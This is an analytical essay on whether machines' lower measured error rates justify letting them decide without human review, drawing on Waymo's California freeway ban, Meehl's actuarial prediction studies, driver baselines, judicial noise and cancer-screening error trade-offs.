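# Comparing machine and human error rates when deciding whether to let machines decide alone

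## The argument from lower error rates, premise by premise

Machines now make fewer measured errors than people at some tasks, including parts of driving and medical diagnosis. Many people think this is enough reason to let a machine decide without a person checking the decision first. The argument is older than the electronic computer, and regulators now have to respond to it.

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from running or testing driverless cars on freeways. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo replied that there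 were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101. By its own count, the company had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Nusca (2026) in *What California regulators want from Waymo*. The bar stays until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, but the cars still run on surface streets. In August, another state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, had approved the service's expansion across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into two new cities, as Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*.

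So the department has to decide what evidence would justify letting the cars back on the freeway, and whether a low crash rate is enough.

### Terms

An error rate is the share of decisions that are wrong, or the number of harmful events per unit of activity, such as crashes per million miles. A machine's error rate means little without a human baseline, a measurement of human performance to compare it with.

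An autonomous decision takes effect without a person reviewing it first, as when a driverless car brakes for a pedestrian. With decision support, a person considers the machine's output and then decides. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton gives the example of a program that estimates the risk of cancer from a photograph of a mole, after which a dermatologist confirms or rejects the finding. The decision would be autonomous if the clinic sent the same program's finding to the patient without review.

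There are also two ways to misdiagnose the mole. A false positive is a diagnosis of cancer when there is none, and it leads to a needless biopsy. A false negative is a missed cancer, which may kill the patient. A doctor and a program can each be right 90% of the time and still make quite different mistakes.

### From parole tables to a general claim

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 people on parole from Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each of them, such as age, type of offense and number of earlier offenses, and counted how many were favorable. Three prison psychiatrists judged parolees' prospects by impression. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would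 succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. The psychiatrists also left a sizable fraction of cases undecided, whereas the count gave a prediction for everyone.

The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about twenty such comparisons in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He called a prediction clinical if a trained person weighed the facts in his or her head, and statistical if a formula or table combined them. One of the studies concerned 343 patients with schizophrenia who were about to receive electroshock therapy. A 30-item scale correctly identified 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, while the psychiatric staff identified 52% and 49%. Many of the scale's items were themselves psychiatrists' impressions, so its lead did not come from using more objective information. Meehl scored one of the twenty studies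 in the clinicians' favor, but its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie, so the clinicians did not outperform the statistical method in any of them.

Meehl's question was narrower than his reputation suggests. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, lists its conditions: there are few possible outcomes, the formula and the human judge use the same data, and the score is an average over many cases. Recht argues that under these conditions the formula wins almost by definition. If 100 prisoners have files that are identical on every recorded point, and 70 of them will keep to their parole, a rule that predicts success for all 100 is right 70 times. A psychiatrist who has only the same files cannot tell which 30 will fail, and can beat 70 only by luck. The same holds if the forecasts are probabilities. Under a common scoring rule, the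 Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average penalty for a forecast of p is then 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p² per prisoner, which is lowest at p = 0.7, the group's own rate. An accurate table of past rates therefore gives the best forecasts those data allow, provided the future resembles the past.

Clinicians objected that they notice things no table contains. Meehl accepted this, and gave the example of a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the forecast to nearly zero. Meehl proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they declare a case to be an exception, and ignoring them if they do worse than the table. "Always the actuary will have the final word," he concluded. He still thought clinicians were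 indispensable for open-ended questions.

Four decades of further studies followed, and William Grove pooled them in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research. He looked for studies published in English since the 1920s that dealt with health or human behavior and measured the accuracy of at least one human forecast and one mechanical one. He found 136, containing 617 separate comparisons, on matters from medical diagnosis to the bankruptcy of firms. He excluded studies in which the clinicians and the formula had judged different people, and comparisons in which clinicians could skip hard cases but the formula could not. He kept studies that gave the clinicians more information than the formula, which most did, and no study gave the formula more than the clinicians.

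For each study, Grove took the median difference in accuracy and called it decisive if it was at least as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were roughly even in 64. A chief aim had been to learn where clinicians do better, so Grove and Meehl were disappointed that the eight studies had nothing obvious in common. Experience and years of training made almost no difference. The full publication, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the average advantage of the mechanical methods at about 10%. A second meta-analysis, published by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, had similar results. By Recht's account, 52% of its 48 predictions favored the statistical method and 10% favored the clinician.

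This evidence is strong by the standards of psychology, and fairly uniform. But nearly half of Grove's studies were ties, and a tie in accuracy is no reason to remove the clinician. Grove and Meehl thought it fair to credit ties to the formula because formulas generally cost less. That was already a move from a finding about accuracy to a view about policy, and they went further, recommending measures to correct what they called "unethical behavior" by many clinicians. Dawes (1979) had argued along similar lines in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He held that even crude formulas that weight every factor equally beat intuition, and he tried to weaken the ethical resistance to using them for important social decisions. One of his examples was the choice of a bullet for the Denver police.

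### The cost of waiting

Slotkin (2026), a neurosurgeon who treats crash victims, bases a modern version of the argument on road deaths in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. He begins with a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, when traffic signals went dark across a third of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped at the dark intersections and waited for confirmation from remote staff. Videos of the stranded cars spread, and a city supervisor called for a hearing, though no Waymo crashed and no one was injured. Slotkin writes that about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day, and that those deaths did not make the news. His figure may be a little high, but his point holds with a lower one. The federal road safety agency's early estimate for 2025, which Skeptic cites in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, was 36,640 deaths, or about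 100 a day.

If a safer machine exists, keeping it off the road is also a decision that leads to deaths. If replacing all human drivers with driverless cars would halve the American road toll, each year of delay would mean some 18,000 additional deaths at the 2025 level. Nobody can name the people who would have lived, so no official has to answer for their deaths, while everyone can see a robotaxi that drives into a construction site. In an earlier article in *The New York Times*, Slotkin compared the situation to a medical trial that doctors end early because the treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes the passage beside an opposing complaint that regulators would surely have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. A defender of driverless cars can reply that deaths in a trial have to be compared with deaths among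 similar patients who did not get the drug, and that on the road the comparison group is everyone who drives.

Slotkin thinks people put up with human error because nearly all drivers believe they are better than average, so they measure the machine against an idealized version of themselves. He writes that they also forgive a person more readily than a machine, because they can blame a person and eventually absolve them. Habit may also explain it, since Skeptic describes human driving as a "mass-casualty system we have normalized". One way to test the role of habit is to reverse the history. If driverless cars had come first, and someone proposed handing the wheel to people who drink, get tired and look at their phones, causing tens of thousands of extra deaths a year, it is hard to imagine a regulator agreeing. Slotkin, too, thinks that familiarity changes what people accept, and he points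 to the history of car safety. The first airbags killed people, most often children and small adults, and the government responded by allowing weaker ones rather than removing them. People also distrusted anti-lock brakes because the pedal felt wrong. He expects the fear of driverless cars to fade with exposure in the same way, until driving is a choice "you'll have to explain". Meanwhile, Massachusetts and Washington State have considered banning autonomous vehicles that have no human driver, according to The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one*.

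Slotkin extends the argument to medicine, where he reports that radiologists' unassisted readings are growing rare for some conditions. In the practice he describes, a radiologist still decides with a machine's support, so an argument for autonomous diagnosis has to go further. On cars, he concedes that the crash figures are Waymo's own, but adds that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions. He also grants that safety data cannot address the fear of losing one's job, because that fear "isn't a misperception".

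Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, go further and argue that driving oneself could become wrong. They assume that driverless cars, meaning cars that need no human attention at all, are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, serve the purposes of travel as well, and impose less risk of death and injury on others. They add the principle that if two ways of reaching the same end are equally available and about equally effective and costly, one must not choose the way that puts others at significantly higher risk. Under these assumptions, driving oneself is the riskier way, so it is impermissible.

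The argument depends mostly on the principle, which Bhargava and Berkey defend by asking why drunk driving is wrong. They answer that the drunk driver exposes others to a risk he could have avoided with modest inconvenience, say by waiting or finding a sober driver. A person who insists on driving when a safer driverless car is available does the same, usually with less excuse, since riding in it takes no extra time. They would count even 5 or 10% more risk to a large population as significant. Loving to drive doesn't excuse the added risk, just as loving to drink doesn't excuse drunk driving, and enthusiasts could still use a racetrack. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard had already written in 2017 that a human driver will become "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot".

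From there Bhargava and Berkey argue, partly by analogy with compulsory vaccination, that the state could ban the production and sale of new human-driven cars for public roads. They would not outlaw driving immediately, because many people could not afford to replace their cars, and for them the cost of giving those cars up would be more than modest.

### The five premises

Neither Slotkin nor Meehl lays the argument out in numbered steps, but it needs premises something like the following to get from a measured error rate to the conclusion that a machine may decide alone.

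1. The machine's measured error rate is lower than the human one.
2. The human in the comparison is the right one.
3. The error rate counts the harms that matter.
4. The measured rate will hold when the machine is in use.
5. Nothing besides error bears on whether the machine may decide alone.

Therefore, the machine may decide alone.

Public debate is mostly about premise 1, because most of the available numbers bear on it. The other premises are easy to overlook because people who cite the numbers tend to assume them without stating them. A driverless car might do better than the average of all drivers, drunk ones included, but no better than a sober driver, and then it matters which of the two a regulator compares it with (premise 2). The Waymo cars that entered the closure on Highway 101 hit nobody, so a count of injuries would leave the incident out even if the road workers were in danger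 (premise 3). Meehl's tables forecast well only while new cases resemble old ones (premise 4). Slotkin's remark is about jobs, which no error rate measures, whether or not they should affect permission (premise 5).

Evidence supports a conclusion when it makes the conclusion more credible, and it is sufficient when we can accept the conclusion without answering any further question. A low crash rate supports letting driverless cars onto a freeway, and a regulator should give it some weight, but it is sufficient only if the other four premises also hold. Bhargava and Berkey argue for a stronger conclusion than most, and their argument requires more than lower risk. It also requires that driverless cars be available, affordable and useful, and it relies on a moral principle.

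Premises that each look safe can be rather less safe together. Someone who is 90% confident of each of the five premises, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only about 59% confident that all five are true. If a premise is false, this argument doesn't establish that the machine may decide alone, though another argument might.

The distinction also helps explain the position in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles could consistently accept every crash figure Waymo has published and still keep the freeway ban if it doubts, for example, that those figures cover what happens when a car meets a closed lane. Waymo could remove that doubt with the right tests. If the objection were instead that the cars put taxi drivers out of work, Waymo could not answer it with any number of safe miles.

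## Which human the machine is compared with

In a hypothetical country, drivers average four crashes per million miles. Sober, alert people drive nine-tenths of the miles and crash three times per million. People who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones drive the rest and crash thirteen times per million. A company's driverless car that crashes 3.5 times per million miles is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a sober, alert one. Even if a regulator accepts the company's figure, it still has to decide which drivers the car must be safer than.

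### The candidates

The average driver is the easiest to measure, because the calculation needs only total crashes and total miles. But the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated, as the UK's Department for Transport points out in *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation on safety rules for driverless cars. It also includes teenagers, and the engineer Philip Koopman estimates in *Beyond Net Risk for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times better than a 16-year-old.

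An unimpaired and attentive driver is sober, awake and watching the road. These terms describe the driver's state, not their skill, so a 16-year-old in her first week of driving can qualify.

A careful and competent driver needs skill as well. *Automated vehicles* (2025), by the British accident-prevention charity RoSPA, describes careful drivers as fully attentive, unimpaired and law-abiding, and competent ones as able to spot hazards early and anticipate what others will do. British law and a draft UN regulation both use this standard, but people disagree about how high it is. In six public workshops held for the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), many drivers thought most people already drive carefully and competently, while many non-drivers, who felt unsafe on the road, did not. The researchers concluded that the criteria should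 describe "only the standard of the very best drivers". A car that crashed 2.5 times per million miles in the imaginary country might pass if "careful and competent" means most drivers and fail if it means the best ones.

An expert is someone with unusual skill, such as a driving examiner. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a standard close to this for its tests of automated lane-keeping. It would define a "careful and competent" driver as one good enough to start training as an examiner.

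The machine can also be compared with the person who is actually available. This matters a great deal in medicine, where the alternative to a program that examines moles may be a dermatologist with a six-month waiting list, or nobody. On the road, the alternative may be a car owner who has had three drinks. A self-driving car might be much safer than he is but a little more dangerous than the sober taxi driver he could have called.

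The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland asked the public about three standards for driverless cars: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who replied agreed that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that.

### Noise, and the judges before lunch

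Drink and phones are obvious reasons why people do badly. Noise, or unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, is harder to see because two people rarely decide the same case separately. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) give the example of two judges in one courthouse who pass different sentences for the same crime. They also describe, in Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a study of judges in which the average sentence was seven years and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

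*How noisy is your company*, published in strategy+business, reports that when underwriters at an insurance company priced identical policies, the median difference between two of them was 55%. If two quotes average $10,000, that means one customer pays $7,250 and another pays $12,750 for the same cover. For claims adjusters valuing identical claims, the median difference was 43%. When 828 executives were asked how much variation they expected between experts, their median answer was 10%.

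Some of this variation arises because some judges are generally harsher than others. In many systems, more of it comes from how particular judges react to particular defendants, which a passage quoted by Econlib calls pattern noise. Mood, fatigue and even the weather also affect sentencing, and *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* (2021) calls these effects "modest but detectable".

Whether a machine makes smaller errors than people can depend on whether it is compared with one person or with the average of several, because averaging reduces noise. The average squared error of a set of judgments equals the square of their bias (the average error) plus the square of their noise (the scatter around that average). Suppose underwriters set premiums $1,000 too low on average, with a scatter of $2,000. In thousands of dollars, their average squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. A program that always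 sets premiums $1,500 too low has an average squared error of 2.25, which is lower than the underwriters' even though its bias is larger. But if four underwriters price each policy independently and the company takes the average, their scatter falls by half and their squared error falls to 1 + 1 = 2, which is lower than the program's.

The best-known evidence of human weakness in court is a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso. They examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges, who stopped twice a day to eat. The judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of each session. That share fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the meal. Many readers concluded that the rulings depended on the judges' blood sugar.

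That conclusion has not held up well. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied the same year that the order of the cases was not random. The parole board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners won about 15% of the time, against 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger's team answered that the drop remained after accounting for legal representation. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner noted that favorable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavorable ones about five, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will have mostly short, unfavorable cases left at the end of a session. His simulations showed that this could produce at least part of the drop without any hunger. Daniël Lakens added in 2017 that the effect was too big to believe, because if hunger changed decisions that much,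 everyone would have noticed the chaos before lunch every day.

Hunger may still have a small effect on judges, which would fit the modest effects that Kahneman and colleagues describe. But anyone who cites the study as a reason to replace judges with software may be blaming the judges for a pattern caused by the order of their cases. If hunger were the cause, the court could try giving judges more breaks before replacing them.

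### Should drunk drivers count?

By Koopman's figures, alcohol plays a part in about 28% of American road deaths, speeding in 26%, distraction in 9% and drowsiness in 2%. One side of the dispute says that drunk, speeding, distracted and drowsy drivers belong in the baseline because driverless cars would replace them too. If someone who would have driven home drunk takes a robotaxi instead, any crash this prevents is a real benefit, and a forecast that omits it is wrong.

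In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, compared Waymo with all drivers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

The other side says that no one should earn a license just by driving better than people who break the law. A driving examiner would not pass a learner who ran a red light just because drunk drivers do worse. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, say that leaving drunk drivers out would be a policy decision to make the baseline an unimpaired driver. Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues write in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that many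 drivers in severe crashes are distracted, drowsy or drunk, and that beating them "only marginally" is not necessarily a worthy aim.

By a rough calculation, most of Waymo's lead could depend on which human drivers it is compared with. Waymo's figure means 32 crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have over the same distance. If alcohol caused 28 of the 100, and sober drivers would have avoided all of those, the baseline falls to 72 and Waymo's lead shrinks from 68% to 56%. Excluding crashes caused by speeding, distraction or drowsiness as well would leave 35 and cut the lead to 9%, on the unrealistic assumption that no crash has more than one of these four causes.

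That surely goes too far, because the percentages come from deaths, and alcohol plays a much smaller part in minor crashes. Drunk drivers also hit sober drivers and Waymos, so some of those crashes belong in both counts. Nor is it enough to subtract the effect of one bad habit, because another may replace it. Scanlon and colleagues cite research in which drivers who were not using their phones were more likely to do something else distracting. Waymo's lead over a sober, law-abiding driver is probably well above 9% and below 68%, but the published totals are not detailed enough to place it more precisely.

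Even a forecast of lives saved has to compare the car with the people who would switch to it, rather than with the average driver. If the imaginary company's car replaced all driving, crashes would fall from 4 to 3.5 per million miles. If only sober people switched, their rate would rise from 3 to 3.5. If the car ran only outside bars at closing time, it might replace driving that has a rate of 13. So someone who wants drunk drivers in the baseline needs to know how many of them take the robotaxi, and how many of the other passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi or a train.

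For the decision to grant a license, the stricter baseline seems more reasonable, since the company chooses how its car drives and can't blame alcohol or fatigue for its errors. But a strict baseline can also lead to deaths. If a regulator bans the hypothetical car because it drives worse than a sober person, some people will drive home drunk instead. Allowing the car only where it replaces the worst driving would prevent some of those deaths, if anyone could identify those situations.

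### Waymo's attentive driver

In 2022 Waymo published a stricter benchmark than the average driver. Its model driver, NIEON, is "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo concedes in *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) that no driver is always this attentive.

The model's reaction time starts when another road user does something surprising, such as turning across the driver's path. It is shorter when the danger becomes clear suddenly than when it develops gradually. Waymo fitted these times to data from real drivers who had their eyes on the road. After reacting, the model brakes, or brakes and swerves, about as hard as people do in real near-crashes.

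Scanlon and colleagues tested the NIEON model on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them. The researchers excluded unsuitable crashes, such as those on faster roads, and replaced one of the original drivers with a simulated Waymo. In 39 simulations, the Waymo had to respond to someone else's mistake. Another vehicle hit it from behind in three of these, and it avoided 20 crashes without an urgent maneuver. The other 16 were emergencies, and the Waymo avoided a collision in 12 of them and NIEON in 10. The Waymo also cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, against 84% for NIEON, mainly because it reacted earlier. NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact in three of its six collisions.

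Two fewer crashes in 16 cases is a small lead, and Waymo supplied the car's software, the simulator and the model driver. But the Waymo did better in all six cases where NIEON crashed, so the result doesn't depend on just one or two cases.

The comparison also covers only emergency reactions. NIEON takes over from the Waymo once the emergency has begun, at the speed and position the Waymo had chosen. In one case this left NIEON with a slightly higher injury risk than in the original crash, because the original driver had been going just below the speed limit and the Waymo was going exactly at it. The test therefore does not measure whether an attentive person would have slowed down earlier. That is a large omission if the standard is a careful and competent driver, since anticipating trouble is much of what RoSPA means by competence. The British government suggests in *Automated vehicles*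 that an ideal driver like this one may resemble a careful and competent driver "under some definitions", but RoSPA's is probably not one of them.

Waymo also uses NIEON to decide whether its software is good enough, and its engineers can make the test easier or harder by changing the model's reaction time. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), they give NIEON slower reactions in conflicts with vehicles than with pedestrians and cyclists, so the software has to do better when the other person is unprotected. That seems sensible, but it means the company sets its own pass mark, and people in the British workshops were uneasy about developers doing that.

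### Nine crashes in ten

On June 17, 2026, the UK government announced its consultation in *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). It claimed that driverless cars might eliminate human error "altogether", and that drivers were "currently" a factor in 88% of recorded collisions, although that figure is for 2020.

The number comes from the opinions of police officers, who can choose up to six factors that may have contributed to a collision they attend. The government explains in its *Guide to road safety and contributory factors for reported road casualties* that officers usually do this without a full investigation and that their choices do not assign blame. The wording of the form also affects what officers record. In 2024, police forces using a new, shorter list of factors recorded bad behavior or inexperience in 75% of collisions, while forces still using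 the old list recorded it in about 64%. RoSPA puts driver or rider error at 61% of recorded injury collisions, so even the British figure depends on what is counted.

The American figure of 94% comes from 5,470 crashes that NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, investigated between 2005 and 2007. Its researchers identified a "critical reason" for each crash, usually the last failure before it, and in 94% of cases assigned that reason to a driver. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2018) warns that a critical reason is neither the cause of a crash nor a finding of fault. Vice points out that people are doing the driving, so the last action before a crash is probably a person's. If machines did all the driving, the same method would probably assign most crashes to machines, even if crashes were rare.

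Even if human error contributes to nine crashes in ten, automation may remove fewer than that, because machines make mistakes that people would not. Suppose machines avoid all 90 of every 100 crashes that involve human error but cause 40 new ones. Then 50 crashes remain. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, estimates that in about 95% of cases where an automated car crashes or hands back control, a human would have found the situation routine. Some human errors will also remain as long as driverless cars share the road with pedestrians and human drivers.

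In *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020), the IIHS estimated how many crashes automation would prevent, using more than 5,000 crashes from the same federal survey. Failure to see or notice something was the only problem in 23% of crashes, and another 10% involved an incapacitated driver. A machine that senses better than a person and can't become incapacitated might prevent these crashes, about a third of the total. Decisions such as speeding contributed to about 40% of crashes, and a machine would avoid these only if its designers put safety ahead of getting the passenger there quickly. According to Fudzilla, a group that included self-driving companies replied that 72% of the crashes were avoidable, counting those caused by speeding and other traffic violations.

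Only the lower estimate assumes that machines will take the same risks as people, so the two aren't directly comparable. Six years later, the IIHS found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers, which is much closer to the companies' estimate. The finding covers only one company in four cities, but it suggests that a machine can avoid far more than a third of crashes if its designers make it drive cautiously.

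### The same driver in a better car

Even if human error contributes to 88% of crashes, there are ways to prevent them without replacing the driver. Automatic emergency braking can stop the car when the driver fails to. An alcohol lock keeps the engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test. If locks on every American car stopped half of all drunk driving, and none of the deaths it causes would have happened with sober drivers, road deaths could fall by about 14%. A roundabout makes drivers slow down, so someone who fails to look is less likely to kill anybody. Britain's road safety strategy aims to keep people's inevitable mistakes from causing deaths.

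A driverless car also needs to be compared with a person driving a car that has the same safety equipment. Koopman and Widen describe how a company could hide a poor result by comparing its car only with the cars already on the road. In their hypothetical example, automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than human-driven ones, but the whole improvement comes from automatic emergency braking, which all the automated cars have and many older cars lack. The new car is more dangerous when the computer drives it than when a person does.

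Suppose existing cars have 100 deaths over some distance, new cars with emergency braking and a human driver have 80, and the same new cars with the computer driving have 90. The company can truthfully say that its cars are 10% safer than the average car. But an owner who lets the computer drive raises the risk by an eighth, from 80 to 90. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the computer driver uses up part of the safety gained from the brakes.

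Systems that steer and brake while a person supervises may already have made some cars crash more often, even though those cars were still much safer than the average American car. Noah Goodall estimated that early users of one such system crashed 11% more often with it on than with it off, after adjustment. These systems are not driverless, so his estimate is weak evidence about Waymo. But Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and the average American car is about 12 years old, so some of Waymo's lead may come from the cars themselves. They probably don't explain most of it, since emergency braking mainly prevents rear-end crashes and a 68% gap is too large for that alone.

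### David Zipper's doubts

David Zipper, a transportation researcher at MIT, argues in his essay *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (January 2026) that robotaxis have not yet been shown to be safer, that they might not reduce deaths even if they were, and that there are cheaper ways to save lives.

On the first point, the researchers Zipper interviewed complained that Waymo controls the data, that it drives mostly on slower city streets, and that software updates could suddenly make its cars safer or more dangerous. Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, though it was not directly responsible for either. At the American average of about one death per 80 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.6 deaths over that distance. Waymo's rate is higher, but two crashes are almost no evidence either way, and two of Zipper's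 experts said that Waymo had not driven far enough to tell. The IIHS study, published six months after the essay, partly addresses his complaint because its researchers do not work for Waymo, though they had to rely on the mileage that Waymo chose to publish. The study doesn't settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths.

Zipper's second point is that comfortable, cheap robotaxis will make people travel more by car. If robotaxis are 20% safer per mile but total driving grows by 30%, crashes rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). This result depends heavily on the 20%. If every car were 68% safer, as the IIHS found for Waymo, driving would have to more than triple before crashes increased. Deaths could follow a different pattern from crashes, and people who switch from trains to robotaxis would be leaving a very safe way to travel. Still, extra driving seems a much weaker objection to a car as safe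 as Waymo's than to one only slightly safer than human drivers.

Zipper also points out that devices that keep cars within the speed limit, narrower lanes, roundabouts, traffic cameras and better bus service already reduce crashes, and that many of them cost little. He worries that politicians will put off unpopular street changes while they wait for robotaxis to solve the problem. This is a good reason not to make robotaxis the center of a road safety policy, but a weaker reason to ban them. Waymo pays for its own cars, and a city can allow them and build roundabouts too, as Zipper acknowledges.

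His best examples are Helsinki and Oslo, which have each gone a full year without a pedestrian or cyclist dying in traffic. Local leaders credited lower speed limits, wider sidewalks, higher charges for drivers and stricter enforcement. Neither city had any robotaxis. People in Helsinki and Oslo presumably get tired and distracted too, so the number of deaths that human drivers cause depends partly on the streets they drive on, which a city can change.

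## What an error rate counts and what it leaves out

Suppose 100,000 people attend a cancer screening program, and 600 of them have the cancer. The doctors who read the scans find 75% of the cancers (their sensitivity) and correctly clear 96% of the healthy people (their specificity). A machine has a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 98%. Everyone agrees that these doctors are the right people to compare the machine with.

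The doctors miss 25% of the 600 cancers, which is 150. They raise false alarms for 4% of the 99,400 healthy people, which is 3,976. The same calculation for the machine gives 210 missed cancers and 1,988 false alarms.

| | Cancers missed | False alarms | All errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 150 | 3,976 | 4,126 | 4.1% |
| Machine | 210 | 1,988 | 2,198 | 2.2% |
| Telling everyone they are healthy | 600 | 0 | 600 | 0.6% |

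The machine makes about half as many errors as the doctors but misses 60 more cancers. The option in the last row has the lowest error rate, but nobody would want to use it. This is possible because a missed cancer and a needless second scan each count as one error in the total.

A better comparison requires deciding how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. If that number is c, the doctors' errors are as bad as 3,976 + 150c false alarms, and the machine's are as bad as 1,988 + 210c. These are equal when 60c = 1,988, or when c is about 33. Anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than about 33 false alarms should prefer the doctors.

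It isn't obvious whether a miss is more or less than 33 times as bad as a false alarm. A false alarm usually means another scan and some anxious weeks, and sometimes a biopsy. A miss can lead to death, but some missed cancers are found soon afterward, and others grow so slowly that they never do any harm. Most patients would probably consider missing a fast-growing cancer well over 33 times as bad as a false alarm, but a plain error rate counts the two equally.

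The ranking also depends on what share of the people tested are ill. If that share were more than one in six, the machine would make more errors than the doctors, although neither had changed. Among 100,000 people of whom 20,000 are ill, the doctors would make 8,200 errors and the machine 8,600.

The machine may just have the wrong setting. Many diagnostic programs produce a score, and the hospital chooses the score above which it calls a patient back. A lower cutoff finds more cancers but causes more false alarms, so this machine might match the doctors on both at a different cutoff. That is a reason to measure both rates, as real screening trials do, before accepting or rejecting the machine.

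### More decisions

An error rate also leaves out how many decisions there will be. Suppose the staff of a benefits agency check 10,000 claims a year for fraud and wrongly accuse 4% of the claimants, or 400 people. A machine halves the rate to 2%, but because it is cheap to run, the agency now checks 30,000 claims a year and wrongly accuses 600 people. The number of errors rises whenever the number of decisions grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

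In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) uses this point against the view that careless human review is acceptable as long as the machine errs less often than people do. Naito argues that where mistakes do great harm, what matters is the absolute number of serious failures. Naito is mainly concerned with patents, lawsuits and scientific papers, which anyone can submit in any quantity. A threefold increase is plausible there. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to drafting with AI. Naito accepts that a hospital with a fixed staff is different, because cheaper diagnosis doesn't by itself increase its caseload.

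Reviewing the decisions may not help much if the number of reviewers stays the same. Suppose the agency's reviewers can check 10,000 decisions a year and catch 80% of the errors in them. Under the old system, they catch 320 of the 400 errors and miss 80. Under the new one, they check only a third of the decisions, which contain about 200 of the 600 errors. They catch about 160, and about 440 get through.

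Whether the extra errors count against the machine depends on what would otherwise have happened to the extra 20,000 people. If they were patients who would have had no diagnosis, the machine would diagnose 19,600 of them correctly and 400 wrongly, and most people would think that worthwhile. But the claimants would otherwise have been left alone, and the 400 whom the agency wrongly accuses get nothing in return.

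### Who gets hurt

Koopman and Widen imagine automated cars that halve the number of road deaths, but everyone the cars harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. At the American death toll for 2025, that would mean about 18,000 dead children a year. They admit that the example is too specific to be likely, but their companion paper, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), describes a similar real case, in which a car with its driving automation switched on hit and injured a child who was leaving a school bus.

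Risk transfer happens when total harm falls but some group ends up worse off than before. Noah Goodall, whom Koopman and Widen quote, gives an example in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. That saves 900 lives overall, but Goodall thinks people may still not accept it.

Robotaxis may pose uneven risks across San Francisco. The city's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis got in its way, and 11 of them happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district, according to Koopman and Widen. This is weak evidence of risk transfer, because the Tenderloin is also one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls and nobody has definitively shown that any of the 74 incidents hurt someone. But a citywide crash rate could not have revealed even a much stronger pattern of this kind.

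Someone who cares only about total deaths will reply that in Goodall's example 900 more people are alive, and that it doesn't matter whether they walk or drive. Koopman and Widen trace a version of this view to a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, which popularized the idea that cars only 10% better than human drivers should go on the road. The reply is hard to dismiss, because keeping the cars off the road to protect 100 pedestrians means letting 1,000 occupants die, and their families would have a complaint too. Most people also walk on some days and ride on others. If they don't know which they will be doing when a crash comes, the cars lower their risk.

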